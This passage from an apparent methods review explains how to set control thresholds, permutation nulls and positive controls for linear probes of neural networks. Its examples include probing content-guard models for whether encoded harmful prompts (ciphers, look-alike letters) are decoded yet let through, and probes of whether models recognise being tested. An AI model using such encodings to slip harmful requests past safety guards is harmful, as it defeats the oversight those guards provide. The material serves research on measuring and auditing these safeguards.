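Mistakenly including a control that the guard can decode usually raises the threshold, which is the mean of the controls' scores plus two standard deviations. Suppose 11 genuine controls have a mean AUROC of 0.60 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which puts the threshold at 0.70. If the guard can decode a twelfth and the probe scores 0.80 on it, the mean rises to 0.617, the standard deviation to 0.075 and the threshold to about 0.77. The threshold can fall if the mistaken control scores near the average, because the standard deviation shrinks, but in this example it would fall by only about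 0.005.

But the argument covers only one direction of error. Training a general model only to classify may also destroy abilities, so a guard may be unable to decode something that its base model can. Researchers would then leave out a valid control. If that control scored 0.75 because of length or format, including it would have raised the threshold in the example from 0.70 to about 0.74. Without it, an encoding that scored 0.72 would pass when it should fail. The smallest margin by which a reported encoding cleared the threshold was 0.052, so an increase of about 0.04 in the threshold would remove most of that margin.

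A threshold that is too high is also conservative only for claims that a guard did represent the content, because it makes real signals easier to miss. Zhang and colleagues allow for this by recording such cases as unmeasured. If someone took the same result as proof that the guard had decoded nothing, the error would favour their conclusion.

Writing out a decoded text is also harder than getting its gist, so a base model that fails every time might still represent that a prompt is about weapons. The study contains some evidence against this. Zhang and colleagues compared the probe's scores on disguised versions of prompts from its training set with its scores on disguised versions of other prompts. On seven combinations of guard and encoding in which the disguise changed only the look or spacing of the text, AUROC was 0.147 to 0.238 higher for the familiar prompts, so the activations still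 identified the individual prompt. On the controls, the difference was between −0.011 and 0.048. The guards apparently recovered very little from the controls, at least in a form that a linear probe could use.

### Checks before accepting a control

The easiest check is to look at the model's answers as well as its accuracy. A model that gives the same answer every time may have a biased threshold, and one that scores well below chance must have some information about the right answer. The model in Dingeto's study that was right 11% of the time on four-option questions fails this check, because chance is 25%.

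If the model's logits are available, researchers can next compute the margin between the possible answers. The margin's AUROC should be close to 0.5, and a value far from 0.5 in either direction disqualifies a candidate. Repeating the measurement with several phrasings and answer labels helps, since a ranking can appear under one prompt but not another. For open-ended questions, researchers can compare the probability the model gives to the correct answer with the probabilities it gives to plausible wrong ones.

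Researchers should then make it easier for the model to give an answer without simplifying the underlying problem. They can restrict the model to the permitted answers, supply the opening words of a longer answer, and add a few worked examples from outside the test set. If a candidate model then starts to succeed, it probably already had the information. If the task has several steps, researchers should test each step separately.

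Withholding is harder to rule out, because a researcher may not know the password or trigger that unlocks the ability. The model's training history helps, as does a short round of further training on the task. If a model is retrained on some forgotten facts and then recalls others that the new training didn't contain, it must have kept them. But if it trains on a few hundred logic problems and then solves new ones, the training may have taught it the skill. The same doubt applies when a model succeeds after lengthy written reasoning.

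A model that fails 100 out of 100 independent attempts could still have a true success rate of about 3%, and no finite set of prompts covers every way of asking. If a candidate model fails one of these checks, researchers can replace it or restrict the claim to the part of the task it demonstrably cannot do.

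## How the control band is set

A probe rarely scores exactly 0.5, even when there is no real signal. Before comparing a capable model with its controls, researchers therefore need a control band, the range of scores they will treat as consistent with no real signal. They can calculate it from the number of examples, estimate it by shuffling labels, or derive it from the scores of several controls. These methods can give quite different values for the upper edge of the band, called the control threshold.

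### The band for a single score

If a probe's scores have no connection with the labels, its AUROC varies around 0.5 with a standard error of

SE = √[(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1) / (12*n*₁*n*₂)],

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. With 100 of each, this is √(201/120,000), or 0.041. About 95% of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of 0.5, so the band runs from 0.42 to 0.58. With only 20 of each, it runs from 0.32 to 0.68.

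The formula assumes that the probe was fixed before any test examples were used. Cross-validation breaks this assumption, as *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) explains. Researchers train the probe on some parts of the data, score it on the rest, rotate the parts and pool all the scores. Each score then depends on the labels of other examples in the same pool. To measure the effect, the paper ran its whole pipeline on random features unrelated to the labels. The scores varied more than the formula predicts.

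The formula also assumes that the examples are independent. Suppose the 100 positives are five paraphrases each of 20 prompts, and the 100 negatives are built the same way. If the probe gives all five paraphrases of a prompt the same score, the AUROC is the same as it would be with 20 positives and 20 negatives. The correct band is then 0.32 to 0.68, and an AUROC of 0.62 that looked significant is well inside it.

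The usual remedy is to treat each group as one unit. *Have I Seen Enough?* calculates its confidence intervals by resampling whole videos, because many of its clips share a video. *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), on how a language model represents demographic identity, includes experiments with 12 pairs of personas and 20 questions per pair. It calculates p-values for these from the 12 pairs, not the 240 answers, by comparing the real result with the results from all 4,096 ways of flipping the signs of the pairs' effects.

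### The best of many layers

With 100 positives and 100 negatives, a single probe on pure noise has a 5% chance of scoring above 0.567. If a researcher tries 64 independent probes and reports the best, the score that noise exceeds 5% of the time rises to about 0.63. Probes on neighbouring layers are not independent, so the right threshold lies somewhere between these figures. A permutation null can find it if every shuffle includes the same search:

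1. Shuffle the labels once and use that shuffle at every layer.
2. Score every layer and keep only the highest score.
3. Repeat this many times and take the 95th percentile of the highest scores as the threshold.

Each shuffle has as many chances to score high by luck as the real labels had, so the search no longer gives the real result an advantage. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which compares the representations of different models, traces this procedure to Westfall and Young (1993), who called it maxT. Using the same shuffle at every layer preserves the resemblance between layers. Separate shuffles would make the layers look independent, which would set the threshold too high.

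The method is also common in brain imaging. *Widespread aberrant functional connectivity throughout the whole brain in obstructive sleep apnea* tested a brain-scan classifier with feature sets of ten different sizes. It recorded the highest of the ten accuracies in each of 10,000 shuffles, then compared all ten real accuracies with the distribution of those maximums.

The correction can be large. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) tests whether a model's activations show that it is familiar with an entity. With the full search repeated in each of 1,000 shuffles, the threshold for the probe was between 0.721 and 0.742 across four models. A single shuffle gave 0.62 to 0.64, so a researcher who ran only one would have accepted a score of 0.70, which is below the threshold from all 1,000. The threshold is high partly because the scores are folded, meaning that the larger of the AUROC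 and one minus the AUROC is reported, so no score can fall below 0.5.

Folding and searching together can account for most of a published result. In *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, Noël (2026) re-examined probes meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Each probe's score is the largest distance of its AUROC from 0.5 at any layer, and its direction is the average difference between paired prompts. Noël removed the direction's meaning by randomly flipping the sign of each pair's difference. Across four models and two prompt formats, the average scores of these meaningless directions were 70% to 116% of the published scores. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, and the meaningless directions averaged 0.220 in one format and 0.203 in the other.

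Researchers can avoid the inflation by choosing the layer on one part of the data and scoring it on another. *Readable, Faithful, Used* searched 1,089 locations in its model, chose the best using three prompt templates and scored it on a fourth. It uses held-out scores for its headline figures and also reports a maximum-based permutation test.

A single maximum cannot test claims about where in the network a signal begins. *One Mistake, Three Layers* (2026) places the start at the first of five consecutive layers that exceed their thresholds. It sets each layer's threshold from shuffled scores at that layer, then tests every shuffle against thresholds built from the other shuffles. The share of shuffles that appear to contain a signal gives the rule's overall false-positive rate. The same check works for any rule a researcher can run automatically.

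### How many shuffles, and of which labels

If *k* of *B* shuffles score at least as high as the real labels, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(*B* + 1), the same formula as for a comparison with random networks. The added 1 counts the real labels as one of the arrangements. With 200 shuffles, the p-value cannot fall below 1/201, or about 0.005, which is the chance that the real labels would score highest of the 201 arrangements if they carried no signal.

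Zhang and colleagues, who take the correction from Phipson and Smyth (2010), warn against reading 0.005 as an estimate in this case, because it means only that no shuffle reached the real score. For example, Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *Cross-subject decoding of imagined speech from scalp EEG*, trained classifiers to identify which word or phrase a person was imagining from EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity through the scalp. They ran 200 shuffles for most classifiers but only 50 for a neural network that was slow to retrain. No shuffle reached the real accuracy in any test, so the p-values were 0.005 for most classifiers and 0.020 for the network. The p-values differ because of the number of shuffles, not the strength of the evidence.

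The lower limit on the p-value matters when researchers correct for many tests. With 64 tests, dividing 0.05 by 64 gives a required p-value of about 0.0008, which takes at least 1,279 shuffles to reach. Building the null from the maximum result in each shuffle leaves only one test, for which 200 shuffles are enough.

Researchers also have to decide which labels to shuffle. The brain-imaging toolkit *MVPANI* follows a standard procedure that shuffles the training labels, retrains the classifier and scores it on the test examples. This suits a probe trained and tested on the same kind of data, because the null should include the chance variation that comes from fitting the probe. *Excess Separability* compared methods with and without refitting on simulated data with no signal. A method that resampled the examples but kept the fitted probe gave false positives in up to 8.7% of runs, at a nominal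 rate of 5%. A permutation null that refitted the probe gave them in 2.0% to 2.5% of runs.

The recipe doesn't suit the transferred probes in the content-guard study, where shuffling the training labels gave a band that was far too narrow. Near-constant output, which Zhang and colleagues blame, can't fully explain this, because AUROC depends only on how the outputs rank, and even tiny differences produce a ranking.

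A more basic problem is that shuffling the training labels replaces the probe under test. Training on real labels may lead a probe to use length, but training on random labels doesn't favor this, so the null leaves out the artifact the researcher is worried about. The length-matched test keeps the trained probes, and a probe that used only length would score about as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

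The number of length groups is also a choice, so Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with 5, 10 and 20 groups. On WildGuard, the result changed for three encodings, the same three that the control threshold later rejected. On Llama Guard 3, the Caesar cipher passed with every grouping, although the base model could never decode it.

### Thresholds from several controls

The Caesar cipher shows why a permutation test isn't enough. Its probe score beat all 200 length-matched shuffles, which, taken at face value, meant that the guard had recognised 77 of 100 harmful prompts and let them through. The probe had probably found a trace of harmfulness in the disguised text that could be detected without decoding it. Other undecodable encodings may leave similar traces, so their scores show how high a probe can score without any decoded content.

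Suppose five controls score 0.52, 0.55, 0.49, 0.58 and 0.56. Their mean is 0.540 and their standard deviation (SD) is 0.035. Three common rules disagree about a new reading of 0.62:

| Rule | Threshold | Reading of 0.62 |
|---|---|---|
| Highest control | 0.580 | Passes |
| Mean plus two SDs | 0.611 | Passes |
| Upper 97.5% prediction limit | 0.648 | Fails |

The two-SD rule assumes that the mean and SD are known, in which case only 2.3% of normally distributed null readings would exceed the threshold. Here, both are rough estimates from five controls. The threshold of 0.611 has a standard error of about 0.03, so another five controls from the same source might easily have given a threshold of 0.58 or 0.64.

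A prediction limit allows for this uncertainty. It is the value that one further reading of the same kind should exceed only 2.5% of the time:

limit = mean + *t* × SD × √(1 + 1/*n*),

where *n* is the number of controls and *t* comes from Student's *t* distribution with *n* − 1 degrees of freedom. The square root allows for error in the mean, and *t* for error in the SD. With five controls *t* is 2.776, so the limit is 0.540 + 2.776 × 0.035 × 1.095, or 0.648 before rounding the SD.

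The highest control score is a simple threshold, but its strictness depends on the number of controls. If a new score comes from the same distribution as *n* control scores, it exceeds all of them with probability 1/(*n* + 1). The table compares the rules, and the two columns that involve the SD assume normally distributed scores.

| Number of controls | False passes, highest control | False passes, mean plus two SDs | SDs above the mean for a 97.5% prediction limit |
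|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 25% | 11% | 4.97 |
| 5 | 17% | 7% | 3.04 |
| 12 | 8% | 4% | 2.29 |
| 30 | 3% | 3% | 2.08 |

With 30 controls, the choice of rule hardly matters. With five, the prediction limit is clearly the best of the three for supporting a claim that a signal exists, because the other two are most lenient when the researcher knows least about the controls. But it also makes real signals easier to miss. A researcher who can add controls will gain more from doing so than from changing the rule.

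*Excess Separability* shows that treating an estimated baseline as exact can overstate a result's significance. The paper compares the suspect test questions with reference questions and subtracts a baseline estimated by splitting the reference set. Across repeated splits in four tests, the baseline's SD was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the permutation null. The paper's one significant result had a p-value of 0.0075 with the baseline held fixed. Including the baseline's variation raised the p-value to 0.0745, and the paper withdrew the verdict.

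### The thresholds in the content-guard study

Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at the controls' mean plus two standard deviations when they have at least five controls, and at the highest control when they have fewer. The fallback is hard to justify, because with four controls a null reading would exceed the highest control 20% of the time. They did not need the fallback, because with the item holdout in place they had 12 controls for Llama Guard 3 (threshold 0.707) and 14 for WildGuard (threshold 0.661).

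The study also checks whether two is a reasonable multiplier for the SD. The valid window runs from the multiplier that puts the threshold level with the highest control to the one at which an encoding that had passed begins to fail. The window was 2.11 to 3.44 for Llama Guard 3 and 1.58 to 2.12 for WildGuard. Under the study's rule, a multiplier outside the window is a defect, so 2 is too low for Llama Guard 3. One control scored above the threshold set from the controls. The procedure excludes controls before making the comparison, so this one did not count as a pass, but an encoding outside the control set with the same score would have passed.

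The breach does not threaten the encodings Zhang and colleagues report, since none of them would fail until the multiplier reached 3.44. The lower end of the window is well justified, because a threshold should reject cases already presumed null. But the upper end depends on which encodings passed, so it measures how strict the threshold can be before a finding fails and cannot show that a stricter threshold would be wrong. The lower end also becomes useless with few controls. The highest of five numbers can never be more than 1.79 SDs above their mean, so a multiplier of two would always exceed the lower end.

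A 97.5% prediction limit would need a multiplier of 2.29 for 12 controls and 2.24 for 14. On Llama Guard 3, 2.29 is inside the window, so the results would not change. On WildGuard, 2.24 is above the window, so at least one encoding would fail, probably the one with accent-like marks. That encoding passed by 0.004, and the check of the guard's verdicts later ruled it out.

Full-width letters scored 0.706 on Llama Guard 3, a thousandth below the threshold. That score is an average over 200 random splits of the prompts, and the middle 95% of those splits ranged from 0.63 to 0.79, so Zhang and colleagues don't base their decision on the narrow miss. They record the encoding as unmeasured and add that it scored below the undecodable Caesar cipher. They describe the encoding that passed by 0.004 as passing but not established.

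All these thresholds depend on the controls behaving as the tested encodings would if the guard had decoded nothing. Most of the controls are ciphers, while the encodings that passed keep recognisable letters or words. When Zhang and colleagues stopped the probe from recognising prompts it had trained on, scores fell by 0.04 to 0.20 for the encodings they would otherwise have reported, but the thresholds moved by only 0.003 on one guard and 0.020 on the other. The bias had barely affected the controls, so none of the three threshold rules could have corrected for it.

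### Nulls that are not centred on chance

Shuffled labels can produce an average score below chance. When Adeika and Osuagwu trained and tested classifiers on the same person's recordings, shuffled labels gave an average accuracy of 0.491 over 40 two-class tests. When they trained on one person and tested on others, shuffled labels gave scores almost exactly at chance. They conclude that a classifier trained on shuffled labels learns a pattern that tends to be reversed in the held-out data.

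An extreme example has ten trials, five labelled A and five labelled B, with one held out at a time. When the held-out trial is an A, the training set has four As and five Bs, so a classifier that always guesses the more common label answers B. When the held-out trial is a B, it answers A, so its accuracy is zero.

Adeika and Osuagwu warn that p-values from a shuffled-label null centred below chance are too small, because even a real accuracy at chance would look better than the shuffles. If the same effect lowers accuracy on the real labels equally, the comparison is still fair. But experimenters often balance the real labels across sessions or blocks, and shuffling may upset that balance, so the effects may differ. Adeika and Osuagwu therefore use an exact binomial test to judge whether accuracy is above chance. In a task with five phrases and 400 trials per person, where chance is 0.200,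 a person's accuracy has to reach 0.235 to pass. They keep the shuffles as a separate check that the pipeline doesn't create a signal.

The average can also be above chance. In one dataset in *Have I Seen Enough?*, labels shuffled within groups gave an AUROC of 0.578. The same control scored between 0.484 and 0.524 in the paper's eight other main tests, so a researcher could not have used one dataset's value for another.

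A control AUROC far below 0.5 needs as much attention as one far above it. *Have I Seen Enough?* checks its datasets before running any model by measuring how well each visible nuisance, such as the number of bursts of video, predicts the label. It measures the distance from 0.5 in either direction because a nuisance with an AUROC of 0.428 is as informative as one at 0.572, since a probe can give it a negative weight. If the distance is too large, the program will not build the dataset, and the researchers must change how they sample the clips rather than relax the limit.

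*Testing the limits of past-adapted explanations by post-endpoint randomisation* (2026), a methods paper that also works with EEG, follows a similar policy. It uses a one-sided test for its main claim, which predicts an effect in one direction, and two-sided tests for its negative controls. A substantial association of either sign in a control means the analysis has to be rechecked. Averaging controls can hide such associations, since controls at 0.35 and 0.65 average 0.50.

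### Matching the conditions and fixing the rule in advance

A control band applies only to readings produced in the same way as the controls, and sample size is the easiest condition to overlook. A control scored on 50 positives and 50 negatives has a standard error of 0.058, compared with 0.041 for 100 of each, so the scores of small controls vary more and tend to raise a threshold based on their SD. A probe trained on fewer examples also learns less, which tends to lower the controls' scores but may not offset the effect of the wider spread.

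*Excess Separability* requires the baseline to be estimated from as many examples as the main comparison. In one simulation, a baseline estimated from half as many examples gave false alarms 21.7% of the time, compared with 6.7% when the sizes matched, but a second simulation showed no difference. The paper asks for a reference set twice the size of the suspect set, so that one half can serve as the comparison and the other as the baseline.

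The number of features in the baseline can matter even more. A simple test that subtracted the baseline's accuracy from the probe's best accuracy gave false alarms in 3% of runs with 96 features and 98.8% with 1,200. The larger baseline had more weights to estimate from the same examples, so its accuracy fell from 65.2% to 57.0%, which made the probe look better.

Prompt format can also move the threshold. Noël found two formats in one study's released code and no record of which had produced the published scores. For Qwen2.5-0.5B, meaningless directions averaged 0.148 in the first format and 0.206 in the second. The model's published score of 0.211 was therefore 2.07 standard deviations (SDs) above the control mean in the first format but only 0.18 in the second. It was the only one of the four models to clear a two-SD threshold in the first format, and two others cleared it in the second.

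Setting the band involves so many choices that a researcher who makes them after seeing the results can often get the preferred answer without meaning to. Noël scored 12 versions of a probing pipeline that all fit the same published description but differed in details such as which layers to search and whether to shorten long prompts. The choice of version accounted for 27.5% of the variation in scores, more than any other single factor. Researchers therefore need to fix these details, as well as the controls, the threshold rule, the number of shuffles and the treatment of near misses, before they see the capable model's score.

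Researchers should also decide beforehand how they will interpret a failed control. *CleanScore* (2026), a paper on detecting whether models have seen benchmark questions, wrote down its decision rules before most of its experiments. Its registered plan includes a larger test that has been designed but not run. If a model's controls in that test show that a key assumption has failed in the conservative direction, the researchers must report the failure as such and may not use it as evidence about what the model has seen. The paper also marks where it departed from its plans. One experiment failed a preliminary check, and the researchers ran it before completing a step the registration required.

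## What a control at chance rules out and what it leaves open

Suppose the researcher fixed the controls and the threshold in advance, and the probe scores 0.52 on the control model, well inside the band. Both models went through the same pipeline with the same labels and prompts, so the result is evidence that none of these by itself produces a signal large enough for the control to detect. If test labels had leaked into the training set, or if harmful prompts were much longer than harmless ones, the control's score would normally have risen too.

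Kamitani and Shirakawa (2026), in *Phantom Evidence*, an essay on false positives in science, express the value of such a check as a likelihood ratio:

Λ = Pr(convincing result | target present) / Pr(convincing result | target absent).

A negative control provides evidence about how often a probe passes when the model lacks the ability, provided that the control repeats the whole analysis, including any search for the best layer. If a probe passes 90% of the time when the ability is present and 5% of the time when it is absent, a pass multiplies the odds that the model has the ability by 18. If the second rate were 50%, a pass would multiply the odds by only 1.8.

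A single clean control is weak evidence about the false-pass rate, the denominator of Λ, because a procedure that passes half of all null cases would still give a clean result half the time. Even 12 clean results from independent controls are compatible, at the 95% level, with a false-pass rate of up to 22%, so Λ could be as low as about 4. This assumes that the researcher didn't also use those controls to set the threshold.

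Kamitani and Shirakawa treat the numerator as close to 1 when a study has enough power, and they note that this is an approximation. In probing, the approximation can be badly wrong, as a later example shows.

### How large a signal a control can miss

With 100 positive and 100 negative examples, the band for a single score ends at about 0.58. If surface cues gave the control a true AUROC of 0.58, its score would still fall inside the band by chance about half the time, and the researcher would report a clean control. The table gives the true AUROC a control needs for its score to land above the band 80% of the time.

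| Examples of each class | Upper edge of the band | True AUROC detected 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| 50 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.56 | 0.58 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.54 |

A control described as "at chance" may exclude almost any spurious signal or only a very strong one, so a confidence interval is more informative. A control that scores 0.52 with 100 examples of each class has an interval of roughly 0.44 to 0.60, so a spurious signal could still produce a score of up to 0.60. Such a signal could account for nearly all of the capable model's result if that model scores 0.62, but it hardly matters if the model scores 0.90.

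### Testing the difference directly

A significant score on the capable model and a non-significant one on the control do not establish that the models differ, though researchers often treat them as if they do. With 100 examples of each class, the standard error at chance is 0.041, so an AUROC of 0.62 is 2.9 standard errors above chance and a control at 0.56 is 1.5 above. If the two scores are independent, the standard error of their difference is 0.041 × √2, or 0.058, so the difference of 0.06 is only about one standard error from zero. Two models with the same true AUROC would differ by at least this much about 30% of the time.

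The scores are usually not independent, because both models read the same prompts and a prompt that is hard for one may be hard for the other. If *r* is the correlation between the two scores and each has standard error SE, the standard error of the difference is

SE × √(2(1 − *r*)).

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 raises *z* to about 1.5, and the difference becomes significant only if the correlation is more than 0.7. Researchers can allow for the correlation by resampling the prompts many times, recalculating both scores on each sample and measuring the spread of the differences.

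Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, used this method to test whether a language model represents the path it decides not to take, comparing the probe with four baselines. The probe was right on 2.0% of problem pairs, and a baseline that used only the average embedding of the prompt was right on none. The 95% interval for the difference, from resampling groups of related problems 10,000 times, was 0.7 to 3.8 points, which excludes zero. But guessing would be right on about 2.8% of pairs, so the probe had only beaten a baseline that did worse than guessing. A researcher needs to test the difference and check that the control isn't far below chance, since a low control can make an uninformative probe look useful.

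### Confounds that come with the ability

Even a control with many examples can fail to reveal a confound that arises only in models with the capability. In the content guards that Zhang and colleagues studied, the probes could recognise disguised versions of training prompts. This item memory raised AUROC by 0.147 to 0.238 when the disguise changed only the look or spacing of the text, but it made almost no difference on the undecodable encodings used as controls.

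Item memory can work only if the guard's activations for the disguised prompt are similar to those for the original, which requires the guard to decode the prompt at least in part. If the guard cannot decode it, the probe has almost no similarity to detect. Adding more undecodable ciphers to the controls would therefore not have helped rule out item memory.

Zhang and colleagues tested probes on Llama Guard 3 using prompts whose letters had been replaced with look-alikes. The highest AUROC fell from 0.985 to 0.845 when they scored the probes only on prompts not used in training. The original figure was already suspicious, because a probe trained on some plain-text prompts and tested on others reached only 0.935 at the same layer and position. There is no good reason to expect a probe to do better on disguised prompts than on plain ones, and they treat such a result as a sign of item memory.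 On WildGuard, with the same encoding, scoring only on held-out prompts reduced the number of harmful prompts that the guard seemed to recognise but let through from 23 in 100 to about four, and the range across random splits included zero.

A probe could also learn to read the model's upcoming answer instead of validity. A model that judges logic well may prepare to answer YES after valid conclusions and NO after invalid ones. If the control model answers YES to everything, its answer never varies, so the probe may score at chance on the control even if it reads only the upcoming answer in the capable model. Researchers have to remove this kind of confound from the capable model's own test, for example by holding out prompts, as Zhang and colleagues did, or by changing which word stands for "valid" from one prompt to the next.

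### Positive controls and injected signals

A positive control guards against a probe that never detects anything, but only if it succeeds for the right reason.

Researchers who decode imagined speech from EEG often check their pipelines on speech spoken aloud. Adeika and Osuagwu (2026), in *How large an effect would we have seen?*, examined this check on a public dataset with four words, where chance is 25%. A classifier reached 42.3% with 128 scalp electrodes and 74.3% with just two electrodes over the lips. In the three frequency bands between 8 and 30 Hz, where activity from the brain's speech-motor areas should appear, it reached only 26% to 27%. The check succeeded mainly because of muscle activity, so it did not show that the pipeline could decode speech from the brain. Adeika and Osuagwu had accepted the check for several months because they expected spoken words to be easy to decode.

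As a positive control, they then took real recordings of inner speech and weakened each person's 8–30 Hz rhythm by a known fraction, in a spatial pattern that depended on the word. They trained two classifiers on these recordings and tested them on held-out trials from the same person. One was a logistic regression on the power in each frequency band, and the other was EEGNet, a small neural network often used for EEG.

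| Reduction in the rhythm | Peak size (µV) | Band power (% correct) | EEGNet (% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 26.6 | 24.3 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 57.8 | 24.8 |
| 20% | 1.08 | 81.7 | 25.7 |
| 40% | 2.16 | 93.0 | 25.8 |
| 80% | 4.31 | 98.1 | 28.8 |

Band power met a preset detection criterion with an effect of 0.54 µV, while EEGNet had not met it at eight times that size. Adeika and Osuagwu trace the failure to how EEGNet averages its signals over time. An oscillation swings above and below zero, so its average is close to zero whether it is strong or weak. A network that squares the signal before averaging detected the effect at 2.16 µV. The amount of training data also mattered. EEGNet reached 66.2% with a 40% reduction when it trained on other people's recordings, which gave it about 11 times as many examples.

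Band power never detected injected effects that changed only the timing of the rhythm relative to the word, however large they were. A null result therefore applies only to the decoder and the kind of effect tested. The same is true of linear probes. Suppose an activation value is +1 or −1, equally often, when a property is present and 0 when it is absent. A linear probe on this value has an AUROC of 0.5, although squaring the value would separate the two cases perfectly.

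An injected signal can also show that a null result is weaker evidence than it seems. In *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence*, Truong (2026) studied checkpoints of small transformers learning modular addition. He briefly tripled the weight decay, a training setting that shrinks the weights, and measured the effect on test loss 500 steps later. He then asked whether 15 measurements of a checkpoint's weights, activations and gradients could help find a checkpoint from another training run that would respond the same way.

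Adding the 15 measurements to the loss and the overall size of the weights improved the matches by 16.1%. Truong compared this with placebos that kept the part of each measurement he could predict from loss and weight size but shuffled the rest between runs. The placebos' median improvement was 12.9%, and 30% of them did at least as well as the real measurements. Most of the apparent gain therefore didn't depend on the new information.

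To find out whether this test could have detected a real effect, Truong added a known signal to the measurements and increased its strength in steps. The test detected the signal reliably once it reached 0.710 on his scale. The corresponding signal in the real measurements was 0.092, nearly eight times weaker, and the test would probably have missed an effect of that size. Truong concludes that insensitivity is an unlikely explanation for the null result, but the experiment supports this only for signals of about 0.710 or more. He acknowledges that it gives no evidence about weaker or non-linear signals.

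Researchers could use injection in the same way with a language model that serves as a negative control. They would shift the activations of the positive examples along some direction, rerun the whole pipeline and increase the shift until the probe detects it. If a probe's scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes, a shift of *d* standard deviations gives

AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

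where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A shift of 0.4 standard deviations gives 0.61. A probe that has to find the direction from limited training data will need a larger shift in the activations before it reaches that score. A natural benchmark is a shift that should produce the AUROC found in the capable model. If the pipeline cannot detect that in the control, a clean control adds very little.

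### A null result caused by the probe

Sion's study shows how easily a null result from a faulty probe can be mistaken for an informative one. He gave Gemma-4-31B-it descriptions of small networks of states. The model had to choose between two first moves, A and B, that led along separate branches to different rewards. In a preliminary test, it chose correctly on all 60 two-step problems and on 48 of 60 four-step problems.

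The probe used the activations just before the model answered to pick, from six candidates, the state two steps along the branch that the model did not choose. Each problem came in two versions, and the probe scored only if it was right on both, so guessing would succeed 1/36 of the time, or 2.8%. Sion included only problems where the model had chosen correctly. On 293 pairs, the probe scored 2.0%. A baseline that used seven features of the text and the model's choice, with no activations, scored 19.5%.

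It would be natural to conclude that the model doesn't represent the path it rejects, but the probe had a more basic fault. It compared the model's activation vector *z* with a fixed vector *e*(*c*) for each candidate, using the score

*s*(*c*) = *z*ᵀ*UV*ᵀ*e*(*c*),

where *U* and *V* are matrices learned in training. The vector *e*(*c*) was the average embedding of the tokens in the candidate's arbitrary name, taken out of context. When Sion tested this probe on states named explicitly in the prompt, it could not reliably identify those either. A simpler positive control would not have revealed the problem, because linear probes could read which move the model would choose with an accuracy of 0.97 or more. The activations held readable information, but the original probe could not connect it to names.

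Sion replaced the fixed vectors with activations from the places where the model read each name. In its best setting, the new probe found the unchosen state in both versions of a problem 68.8% of the time. But only two states lay at the unchosen state's depth, one on each branch, so a probe could identify the chosen state and find the other by elimination. A control that did this scored 81.8%. This confound also depends on ability, since a model that cannot work out which branch to choose would have no chosen state to identify.

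A third design removed the shortcut. Two states now followed the first state on the unchosen branch, one leading to a reward and the other to a dead end, and they swapped roles between paired problems. In the main condition, the text that differed between the problems came after the model had read both states' names, so the activations for the names were identical. A decoder that used only those activations and the model's choice would give the same answer for both problems, so it could be right only half the time.

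The first run gave an accuracy of 0.479, which is at chance. This time Sion had set a positive control in advance, which required the probe to identify the first state on the chosen branch from 12 candidates with an accuracy of at least 0.80. It reached only 0.399, so he recorded the result as inconclusive. Part of the trouble was that he had chosen the layer by how well the probe read the unchosen path, which amounts to choosing at random if no layer carries a readable signal. In the next run he chose the layer using the positive control and trained on more problems.

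| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Positive control (0.80 required) | 0.399 | 0.886 |
| Unchosen path (chance 0.5) | 0.479 | 0.521 |
| Status | Inconclusive | No signal detected |

The two scores for the unchosen path are equally unimpressive, but only the second is informative. Its interval runs from 0.480 to 0.557, so a small effect may have gone undetected. Sion estimated that another 600 groups of problems would have only about a 35% chance of detecting an effect of 0.02. In another condition, where the model read the differing text before the names, accuracy was 0.703, so the unchosen path is readable in some circumstances, though perhaps only by combining the final activations with those for the names.

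The original probe would almost certainly also have scored near chance on a model that lacks the capability, and a researcher could have reported that as a successful negative control. Researchers should therefore run the positive control on the control model too, using a property that model is known to have. The positive control should also require the probe to read the same kind of information from the activations as the main task does. If the main task is to match activations to names, predicting a yes-or-no answer is too easy a test.

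### Decodable information the network may not use

Even when a sensitive control scores at chance, the result doesn't show that the capable model relies on the information the probe decodes. Showing that requires intervening on the model's activations.

The most common method, single-direction ablation, removes the direction the probe found. If *ŵ* is the probe's weight vector scaled to length 1, each activation *h* becomes

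*h*′ = *h* − (*h*·*ŵ*)*ŵ*.

Researchers usually take a large fall in the model's accuracy after an ablation as evidence that the model needs the property, and no fall as evidence that it does not. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, objects that both conclusions assume the ablation removed the property, which it generally does not.

Jiang trained small networks of several architectures to track a running state. Depending on the task, this was whether a string had contained an odd or even number of 1s so far (parity), the combined effect of a series of permutations, or how deeply brackets were nested. Jiang then ablated the probe's direction and trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of 60 cases, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original's. In one transformer on the bracket task, accuracy was 1.000 before and after the ablation.

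For example, suppose a network stores a property *y* twice, as *h* = (*y*, *y*), and the probe reads the first number. Ablating that number gives *h*′ = (0, *y*). The old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* perfectly from the second number. The network's accuracy collapses if its later layers use the first copy and stays the same if they use the second. Neither result shows whether the network can do without *y*, because *y* is still present in both cases.

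Jiang's criticism is strongest against concluding that a network doesn't use a property because removing a direction has no effect. A large fall in performance is still informative, provided that removing random directions with similar variance does little harm, as it did in his experiments. In the two-number example, such a fall shows that the network used the first copy. It doesn't show that the network needed the property itself, and in a real network the direction might also carry other information that the task requires.

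Iterative nullspace projection is a more thorough method. It removes the probe's direction, trains a new probe on what remains, and repeats until no linear probe beats chance or it reaches a set limit. Elazar and colleagues used it in the 2021 study of part of speech described earlier. Deleting many directions can damage a network regardless of what they encode, so Jiang compared each result with the result of deleting the same number of random directions. He measured the loss as a share of the network's accuracy above chance.

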